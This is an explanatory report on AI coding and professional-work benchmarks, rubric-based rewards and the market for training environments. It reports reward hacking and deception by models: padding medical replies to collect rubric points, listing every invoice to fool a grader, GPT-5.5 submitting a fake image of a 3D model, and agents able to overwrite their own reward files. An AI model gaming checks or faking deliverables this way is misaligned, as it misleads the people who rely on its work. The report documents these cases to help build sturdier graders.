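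Each criterion in a task's rubric has a weight, and some are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the patch if it failed them. The score follows a simple rule:

score = total weight of the criteria passed, if the patch passes every blocker; otherwise 0

One published task shows how strict this is. The model has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program works correctly now, but the warning would split in two if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output. The maintainer made this a blocker.

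With invented weights for that task, two patches might compare as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear in the right place (blocker) | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests still pass (blocker) | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Long warnings use LOG_WARNING throughout (blocker) | 15 | Pass | Fail |
| New tests fail on the old code | 15 | Fail | Pass |
| Code is easy to read | 10 | Pass | Pass |
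| Weight passed | | 85 | 85 |
| Score | | 85% | 0% |

The rule stops a model from making up for a serious fault with tidy code, but it can also exaggerate small faults. In an ordinary code review, the maintainer would probably ask the contributor to change the long warning, which would take a minute. FrontierCode gives the model no chance to revise, and the task description didn't mention long warnings. Cognition expects a capable agent to infer such preferences, whereas OpenAI's auditors treated unstated requirements in SWE-bench as defects. Whether it is fair to expect the inference depends on how clearly the existing code shows the convention, and FrontierCode leaves that judgement to the maintainers and reviewers.

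### What a handwritten task costs

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours on the set. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would cost at least $4,000 per task. OpenSWE, the large, automatically built collection in the previous section, cost about $20 per task.

Much of the time goes into testing the grader. The author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Cognition's agent also looks for ways to cheat. Next, the author writes four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check whether the weights separate good work from poor. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random sample themselves.

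Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they also describe the 81% as a reduction in false positives alone. The figure is harder to interpret than Datacurve's result because it is only a relative improvement.

At this price, handwritten tasks suit a test of a hundred or so items better than a training set of tens of thousands. A company can still reuse the method of attacking its own graders. For its coding model SWE-2, described in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it tripled its number of reinforcement-learning environments and used earlier versions of the model to strengthen the graders in repeated rounds. The training reward was

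R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of reasoning effort. Unlike FrontierCode's score, S gives no partial credit for quality.

### How long the tasks stayed hard

DeepSWE had little headroom despite its large tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 70% at launch, although Claude Haiku 4.5, which had got 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, scored zero. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a top score of 79.0% on v1.1, which Meta reported for its Muse Wonder model in October. The highest listed score that Datacurve measured itself is 74.1%, for GPT-6 Astra.

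DeepSWE no longer separates the leading models well, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists it as unsaturated. The top five scores on LLM Reference's list lie within 3.5 points. With 113 tasks, the standard error of the gap between first and fifth is about 5.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself. This puts DeepSWE close to what Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. The developers also used different agent software for some of these scores.

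FrontierCode started with much lower scores, partly because Cognition emphasised the hardest tasks. It divided the benchmark into three nested sets: Extended has all 150 tasks, Main has the hardest 100, and Diamond has the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Since each set contains the next, the scores on the other two groups of 50 follow by subtraction:

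middle 50: 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55.2%

easiest 50: 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3 = 86.8%

So Opus 4.8 already did well on a third of the tasks. If Cognition ranked difficulty by models' results, faulty tasks may also be concentrated in Diamond, as they were among the questions that models failed in Humanity's Last Exam.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the day after FrontierCode appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the model scored 29.3%, more than double Opus 4.8's result on Diamond. By October, the best score on the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1, a revised version, was 54.6%.

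Cognition then replaced many of the tasks. Compared with version 1.1, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 55% more repositories, 43% more blockers per task, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines. It also adds security and performance work and puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if the same bug occurs in two related functions and the prompt mentions only one, the model has to find and fix both.

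| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version lowered the top score by only nine points, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Adding blockers would by itself widen the gap somewhat. Suppose a strong model meets each blocker 95% of the time and a weaker one 85%, and each result is independent. The strong model would then meet all of five blockers in 77% of attempts and the weaker one in 44%, a gap of 33 points. With seven blockers, the figures would be 70% and 32%, a gap of 38 points.

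### New when written, public afterwards

Original tasks protect against memorisation only until someone publishes them. DeepSWE's solutions were never submitted to the projects, so a model trained before the release could not have memorised them. In June, Datacurve searched the projects for similar code that other developers might have added since, and found none.

The public files on the download page for Datacurve's *DeepSWE* include the tests and the reference solutions, so a model trained after May 2026 may have seen them unless its developer removed them from the training data. Epoch AI notes that agents have no internet access during the test. They therefore can't look up the solutions, but they could still remember them from training. This could have affected the scores of any of the recent models at the top of the list. Testing those models on a second, private set of tasks from the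 same writers would show whether it did.

FrontierCode has the opposite strengths. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but some of the solutions were public before the benchmark existed. The reference solution differs from the project's own code change in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of those in version 2.0. In the rest, a model could have learned the solution from the project itself. Even where the two differ, the maintainer may have corrected only a small detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that a run scores zero if the agent consults a source containing the solution, but that rule also doesn't cover solutions the model memorized in training.

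Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from checking it. Kim was able to audit DeepSWE, at a cost of less than a dollar, because Datacurve had published everything. Outsiders can't audit FrontierCode this way, so they have to trust Cognition's account of its reviews.

### Two companies with something to sell

Datacurve has a commercial reason to show that its programmers write better tasks than those at rivals such as Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro. Shi describes DeepSWE as part of an effort to show what makes data good and whether Datacurve's own data improves models. The comparison of graders is therefore useful advertising for Datacurve, though others can use the public files to repeat it with a different judge.

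Cognition has a greater potential conflict of interest, because it ranks its own model against competitors' models on tasks that only it can inspect. There is little sign that it favoured SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth in version 2.0 among the eight models it compared on both versions.

The results are also a rough test of whether Cognition trained SWE-2 too narrowly for its own benchmark. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If that training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on FrontierCode 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new tasks in version 2.0. The lead rose from 5.8 points to 6.2. Cognition also reports a 5.8-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4, which it didn't build.

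## GDPval, APEX and the Remote Labor Index: professional work as a test

FrontierCode combines a maintainer's rubric with tests that a program can run. Most office work has no such tests. Two good consultants would seldom produce the same slide deck for a client, so a grader has no answer key to compare either deck with. Three benchmarks of professional work handle this in different ways. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. APEX-Agents uses a checklist for each task and comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a client would have accepted the result.

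### GDPval: experts compare finished work

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. To choose the occupations, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

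Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the GDPval tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. The average task takes a professional seven hours. One reviewer first checked that each task followed the project's rules, and a second, from the same occupation as the writer, checked that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. A third then worked with the writer to improve it. Tasks received five human reviews on average.

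To grade a model, OpenAI gives another expert in the occupation the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank, so nobody has to define a good deliverable in advance. In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

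Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues count two identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie against a win as half, and opposite verdicts as none. By this measure, experts agreed 71% of the time, while two people tossing coins to pick a winner would agree half the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. On a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. Combining them evens out random disagreement but not a bias that most experts share.

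Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also built a cheaper automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less closely on OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output more highly. OpenAI still recommends human grading. It has published the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks and lets others use the automated grader.

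### APEX-Agents: a checklist for each task

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor built simulated workplaces, or "worlds", before creating the tasks. Teams of experts took roles such as partner and analyst, and spent five to ten days on a project for a client played by another expert. Their emails, spreadsheets and slides became the files of a world. The 33 worlds have an average of 166 files each. A model can use applications such as mail and spreadsheets, but not web search.

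Experts then wrote 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The 256 contributors had 12.9 years' experience on average. They could try a draft on three leading models and revise it to make it harder. They estimated that the tasks take a professional 1.8 hours on average.

Most of these tasks end in a short answer. In one, the model must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from one file and earnings from another. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the model to create or edit a file. As in FrontierMath, the work may be long, but the writers designed the tasks so that the result is easy to check.

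Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, with an average of about four. All of them are essential, so an attempt passes only if it meets every one, just as a FrontierCode patch must satisfy every blocker. Google's Gemini 3 Flash grades each criterion separately as met or not met. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 98.5% of 747 comparisons.

This is much higher than the agreement on GDPval, mainly because the question is narrower and people seldom disagree about whether a message contains a particular figure. The judge wrongly rejected only 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met, but such errors add up across a rubric. If they were independent, the judge would fail about 7% of fully correct answers to a task with four criteria. The real figure may be lower, since the judge accepted all 480 of the experts' reference answers.

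To check the tasks, experts who had not worked on them completed 96 from scratch. They found minor problems in 10%, and Mercor looked for the same problems in the rest. Mercor has published all the prompts, rubrics, reference answers and files, so outsiders can audit the benchmark, but developers can also train on it.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought most of their benchmark's tasks as finished projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the job marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each past project. After several rounds of review, the benchmark has 240 projects, including a few from other sources. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects range from architecture and 3D animation to audio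 editing. Half took more than 11.5 hours to complete, and the average was 28.9 hours.

Most of this work was done before the benchmark existed, so the people who did it had no reason to make it easy to grade or hard for models. But the selection still favours work that suits a test, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved dealing with a client or working in a team, and files that evaluators could not open in a web browser.

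Three people compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority accepts the AI deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

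"Remote Labor Index: Measuring AI Automation of Remote Work" reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliable grading, because nearly every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about as often. Agreement on work by newer models, which pass far more often, would be more informative.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
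|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work | Projects staged by experts | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 1.8 hours (estimate) | 28.9 hours |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | A model with a rubric | Three human evaluators |
| Reported agreement | 71% between experts | 98.5% between model and experts | 94.4% between evaluators |
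| Public tasks | 220 | 480 | 10 |

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

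Better agent software accounts for some of the rise up to July. In that round, a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The testers evaluated it on only 218 of the 240 projects, but even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which came second with 8.3%.

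The Center for AI Safety also tested whether models could replace the human evaluators. 新智元 reports that automated judges calibrated on older models ranked the new models in roughly the right order, but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model file.

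Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on APEX-Agents, 24.0%, when the benchmark launched in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads with 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but that score is on version 1.1 of the tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Mercor's older APEX-1 benchmark uses single questions instead of simulated workplaces. Its 400 private cases cover banking, consulting, law and medicine, according to *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 led APEX-1 with 67.0% in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 now leads with 75.6%.

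The same model can score much lower under a stricter rubric. Sonnet 5.5 also leads *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from another data company, Surge AI, but with only 10.8%. To pass a task, a model has to meet at least 95% of the criteria, some of which concern problems the client didn't mention. In one task, a client asks which of two dates is better for selling her home. A sale on either date qualifies for a tax exemption, but a good adviser would warn her that the exemption expires some months after the later date. GPT-6 Astra missed this in all five attempts, while Opus found it in all five.

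Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the rubric on average. In a later test of six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### HealthBench: turning a rubric into a score

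HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, uses rubrics with partial credit. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or around ten per conversation on average. A model judges whether the last reply meets each criterion.

Criteria for things a reply should do carry positive points, and criteria for harmful or unhelpful things carry negative points. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

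score = points for all criteria that apply / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent writes only that their baby has a fever. An invented rubric might work out as follows for one reply:

| Criterion | Points | Applies? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +6 | No | 0 |
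| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The positive points total 30 and the reply earns 15, so it scores 50%. Without the aspirin, it would score 80%. A single reply can score below zero, but the benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. Under the APEX-Agents rule, this reply would fail.

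Each criterion in such a rubric has to be specific enough for a judge without medical training to apply, and its points have to reflect how much it matters. The writers also have to anticipate mistakes, since a dangerous suggestion loses no points if no criterion covers it.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring each of the model's attempts. Partial credit helps because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If eight attempts at an APEX task all fail, but some meet three criteria and others only one, rewarding the share of criteria met still gives them different scores. Vidgen and colleagues therefore recommend that share as a training signal, although their leaderboard counts only complete passes.

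Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one experiment, they set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and used about 3,500 of the others for training. They trained some versions of the model with the physicians' rubrics, some with rubrics written by a language model and, for comparison, some with a judge that scored each reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

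| Training method | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a good reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' own. Developers can therefore produce rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts at lower cost, as Gunjal and colleagues did for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts in their main experiment. Training on the science rubrics also improved scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where a model can't gain by learning to write answers that a particular grader scores highly. The HealthBench gains could have come from such learning,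 because GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards during training and graded the results.

Removing the negative criteria from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics in evaluation and training, describes work that combined the two types of reward, using answer checking for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. The combination did better than either type alone.

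### Meeting the criteria without doing better work

A model trained this way may exploit a weak judge or an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately. They trained a Qwen model on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three leading models from different companies check the judges' verdicts.

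At regular points in training, the researchers examined the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge on medical prompts, all three checkers rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges typically erred by giving credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

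The other problem remained even with a better judge. The three checkers compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies were about one point more complete, but nearly one point less accurate and three points less concise.

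The likely reason is that about 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, while less than 9% depended on whether the reply was correct or avoided a fault. Longer replies could earn more points, but they also contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and all the judges were models, which may share a bias toward shorter replies.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how points are added up. In the fever example, a reply that meets every positive criterion except the one for urgent care scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. A safer, shorter reply that mentions urgent care and asks the baby's age scores 53%. A model that struggles with the medical decision can therefore score higher by adding easy advice.

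The paper's experiment trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate group of physician-written criteria, which check whether a reply gets the main decision right for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered a short message about a baby's fever with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

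Making the replies 42% shorter did not restore the score on the physicians' separate criteria. Changing the scoring rule helped more. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave points only if a reply met every criterion in a group and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained under this rule scored 35.0 on the ordinary criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. The untrained model scored far higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, but its cautious replies left out most of what the ordinary criteria required.

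Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. In the same study, judges without a rubric preferred the trained models for writing and, less clearly, for dialogue. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment on following complex instructions, with criteria curated by experts. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while replies became a third shorter. The researchers chose the best version of the model using the same 81 prompts that produced these scores, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

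Other researchers change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of it at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. The training score can't show whether either method works, because it also rises when a model exploits the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* therefore grades the replies again with a stronger judge from another company and tracks the gap between the two judges' scores.

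### Which jobs get tested

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government database of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembled. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) but only 924 tasks (5%).

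| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Benchmarks cover no occupations in six of the 22 job families. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Among work that AI could plausibly do, benchmarks favour occupations with high total wages. They cover many of the tasks lawyers do, but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. GDPval deliberately selected occupations by total wages, and clients who pay for training data have similar reasons to start with expensive work.

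Mercor sells expert-written tasks, so it benefits commercially if its map shows many gaps. Its selection rules also make the gaps look larger. It generally required benchmarks to have at least 25 public tasks, but made an exception for its own. The Remote Labor Index has 10, so this rule would exclude it. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, and acknowledges that this understates coverage of the most heavily tested fields, such as software engineering. It left out saturated benchmarks too, so some work may appear untested because models already do well on the tests for it.

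## Companies that sell environments for training and testing

Mercor publishes the APEX benchmarks, but its main business is selling training data to AI developers. It is one of a growing number of companies that write tasks, build the simulated software in which a model carries them out, and sell both. Most of this trade is private. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in it, at start-ups that build environments and at large and small AI developers. They identify their sources only by role, and some of those sources are sellers, so the figures are best read as rough market estimates.

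One environment they describe is a copy of Airbnb's website, where a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel, where it might have to build a table of revenue by region. Simulated applications like these can each support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

Requests for reinforcement learning far outnumber those for benchmarks, according to the supplier's estimate quoted in the first section. A founder said developers that trail the leaders tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Suppliers often can't tell how a customer uses a task after delivery.

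### What a task costs

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000, for complex software work |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The price of a task is often less than the cost of training on it. Mechanize, the start-up that Tamay Besiroglu co-leads, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. A faulty task wastes that money too:

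cost per usable task = (price + computing cost) / share of tasks that are usable

Suppose that a developer spends $2,400 on each task in addition to its price, and that 60% of a supplier's $200 tasks are usable. Each usable task then costs the developer $2,600 / 0.6, or about $4,330. If another supplier charges $1,500 per task and 90% are usable, the cost per usable task is the same ($3,900 / 0.9). The developer could therefore pay the second supplier more than seven times as much per task and spend no more per usable task. In practice, the higher usable rate is worth less than this, because a developer can drop many faulty tasks after a few failed attempts.

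The premium for exclusive rights suggests how many customers a supplier expects. A supplier that can sell a task to four or five developers needs to charge about four or five times as much to sell it to only one. Tasks sold without exclusive rights may therefore be used to train several competing models.

AI companies spend heavily on environments, but much less than they spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Coding environments remain in high demand, and demand for office-work environments is growing quickly. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve a model's other abilities.

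### From brief to delivery

Suppose a developer orders tasks in which a model handles a company's accounts. In the brief, the developer specifies the type of software, the work and the range of pass rates it wants. The supplier recruits an accountant, who writes a task in which the model must find the invoices the company paid twice in March and list the refund due for each in a spreadsheet.

Engineers build the environment, which contains a copy of an accounting program, 400 invoices, a mailbox and an empty spreadsheet. The accountant plants three double payments among the invoices and writes down the correct refunds. A short program grades the model by checking its spreadsheet for those three refunds.

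A second accountant then solves the task blind, without seeing the answer. She lists only two refunds, because an email in the mailbox shows that one supplier has already returned the money. She is right, so the author corrects the answer key. Her solution also shows that the task is possible. One founder told Barber and Denain that buyers avoid tasks with a pass rate of zero unless someone has solved them blind.

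Next, the supplier runs a model on the task 64 times, and three attempts (4.7%) pass. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The second rule would wrongly reject about 27% of the tasks that the model solves 2% of the time if the supplier makes 64 attempts, and about 8% if it makes 128.

Someone also has to read the successful attempts. In one of the three, the model listed all 400 invoices as double payments, and the grader accepted the list because it included the two correct refunds. When the engineers change the grader to reject extra entries, the pass rate falls to two in 64, or 3.1%. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to such reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for it.

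The supplier delivers the prompt, environment, grader, reference solution and test results, and the developer checks a sample before accepting the batch. The developer may want some tasks that its model can't yet solve, because they can become useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and said that a developer might drop a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts still contains both passes and failures 94% of the time, so the model can still learn from the task. But the developer probably gets more from using the computing time on a harder one.

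Interviewees found it harder to maintain quality across thousands of tasks than to recruit experts. For example, a contractor may use a language model to write a task, so the supplier needs people who can notice this.

### Why a correct reference solution is not enough

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model that operates computers, gives a minimum condition for a grader. If E₀ is the environment before the model starts, E* is the environment after a reference solution, and R is the grader's verdict, then

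R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The first part catches tasks that are already complete at the start and graders that accept everything. The second catches graders that reject everything and reference solutions that don't work. But these are only two of the many states in which a model might leave the environment. In the accounting example, both a loose grader and an overly strict one would pass:

| Spreadsheet | Correct verdict | Loose grader | Strict grader |
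|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, as at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reference solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 400 invoices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The right refunds in a different order | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Tencent's researchers therefore add two kinds of probe. A hard negative is a plausible but wrong result, made by changing a correct one, and the grader should reject it. An alternative positive is a correct result that differs from the reference, and the grader should accept it. The last two rows of the table give a simple example of each.

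The researchers also have one AI agent build the environment and the reference solution, and another write the grader from the task description without seeing how the first agent reached its solution. This makes the two agents' work less likely to contain the same mistake, though both could still misread the description in the same way. When real attempts reveal a fault, the researchers can repair any part of the task, but the repaired version has to pass all the checks again.

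A mistake shared by the reference solution and the grader is especially hard to notice. Suppose a task asks for the positive solution of x² + x = 12, which is 3. The author's program gets a sign wrong and calculates 4, and the grader uses the same program to get the expected answer. The reference solution passes, but every model that answers 3 fails. Putting 4 back into the equation exposes the mistake, because 4² + 4 is 20, not 12.

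*K2-Horizon* calls this a concordant bug. Its developers found that such bugs were the most common reason solvable tasks looked unsolvable. They now keep the reference solution's code separate from the grader's and, as a third check, substitute the expected answer back into the original problem.

### K2-Horizon's science tasks

The K2-Horizon team has published its methods in unusual detail. Its "task factory" turned science problems into 9,220 tasks for reinforcement learning. Of these, 5,517 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 3,703 from research papers. A coding agent carried out the work unsupervised, following written instructions:

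1. It read a log of earlier attempts to see which subjects were missing and what had gone wrong.
2. It chose a problem with a definite answer that a program could check, and rejected proofs and matters of opinion.
3. It calculated the answer, wrote the task and ran the reference solution through the grader. After three failures, it abandoned the task.
4. It had an openly available model attempt the task four times, and examined why each attempt had passed or failed.

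The fourth step uses the attempts to check the task as well as the model. If the model misreads the same sentence in all four attempts, the wording is probably ambiguous. If it gives the same "wrong" answer each time, the grader may be at fault, but the model may also have repeated a real mistake. On one materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion where they should have multiplied, and the grader was right to reject them.

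The team labelled 65% of the tasks hard, 31% medium and 4% easy. Four attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty, since a model that solves a task 20% of the time fails all four attempts 41% of the time. The agents also tended to choose the same few types of problem. In materials science, most tasks were about two kinds of calculation until the team assigned each agent its own subfield.

Every task had to pass three further checks. The grader had to accept the reference solution. It also had to give zero to a set of empty, malformed, incomplete and wrong answers. The third check was an audit for ways to get full marks without doing the work, such as finding the answer in a file or changing the tests. A second model, which had not seen the task being written, then reviewed the result.

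The largest group of loopholes came from how the team ran the tasks. The model had administrator rights on the same system that later ran the grader, so it could write its own reward in advance or leave a program running that changed the reward after grading. The team removed those rights and had the grader clear the reward files and stop leftover programs, and later audits found no more loopholes of this type. Other graders tested a fixed sample of cases, so a model could pass with a table of 25 memorised answers.

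For some tasks, the team wanted to reward partial progress. It took working code from published research and asked the model to improve a measured result within ten minutes. If a lower number is better, the reward is

R = (b − m) / (b − t)

where b is the starting result, t the target and m the model's result, and R can't go below 0 or above 1. If the starting error is 10% and the target is 6%, a model that reduces the error to 7% earns 0.75.

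For tasks based on machine-learning theory, a model also tried to solve each one from its text alone and reported any missing assumptions. This resembles the second accountant's blind solve, but when another model wrote the task, both models may miss the same problems. The factory produced thousands of tasks by having models do most of the writing and checking, and the report doesn't describe a person solving each one. Despite this large supply of audited tasks, expert-level science remained the largest K2-Horizon model's main weakness compared with similar open models.

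### The same tools and companies

The K2 team stored its science tasks in the format of Harbor, a tool from the makers of Terminal-Bench. A developer can run the same files to get a benchmark score or a training reward. Prime Intellect's public hub works similarly, though its environments use a lighter software library. The company also pays outside programmers to build environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks.

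Commercial suppliers also combine training and testing. Surge AI sells environments and publishes the tax benchmark DAYJOB. Mercor's website lists the APEX benchmarks beside "Off-the-shelf data". Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company uses the same experts, evaluation methods and training tools in its work for AI developers and for other businesses. He also describes a strategy he sees across the industry, in which companies build public tests, train a cheaper model, and then train models for their customers.

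Mercor expanded its supply of environments in 2026 by buying Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before the purchase, which raised a question about his interests. In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

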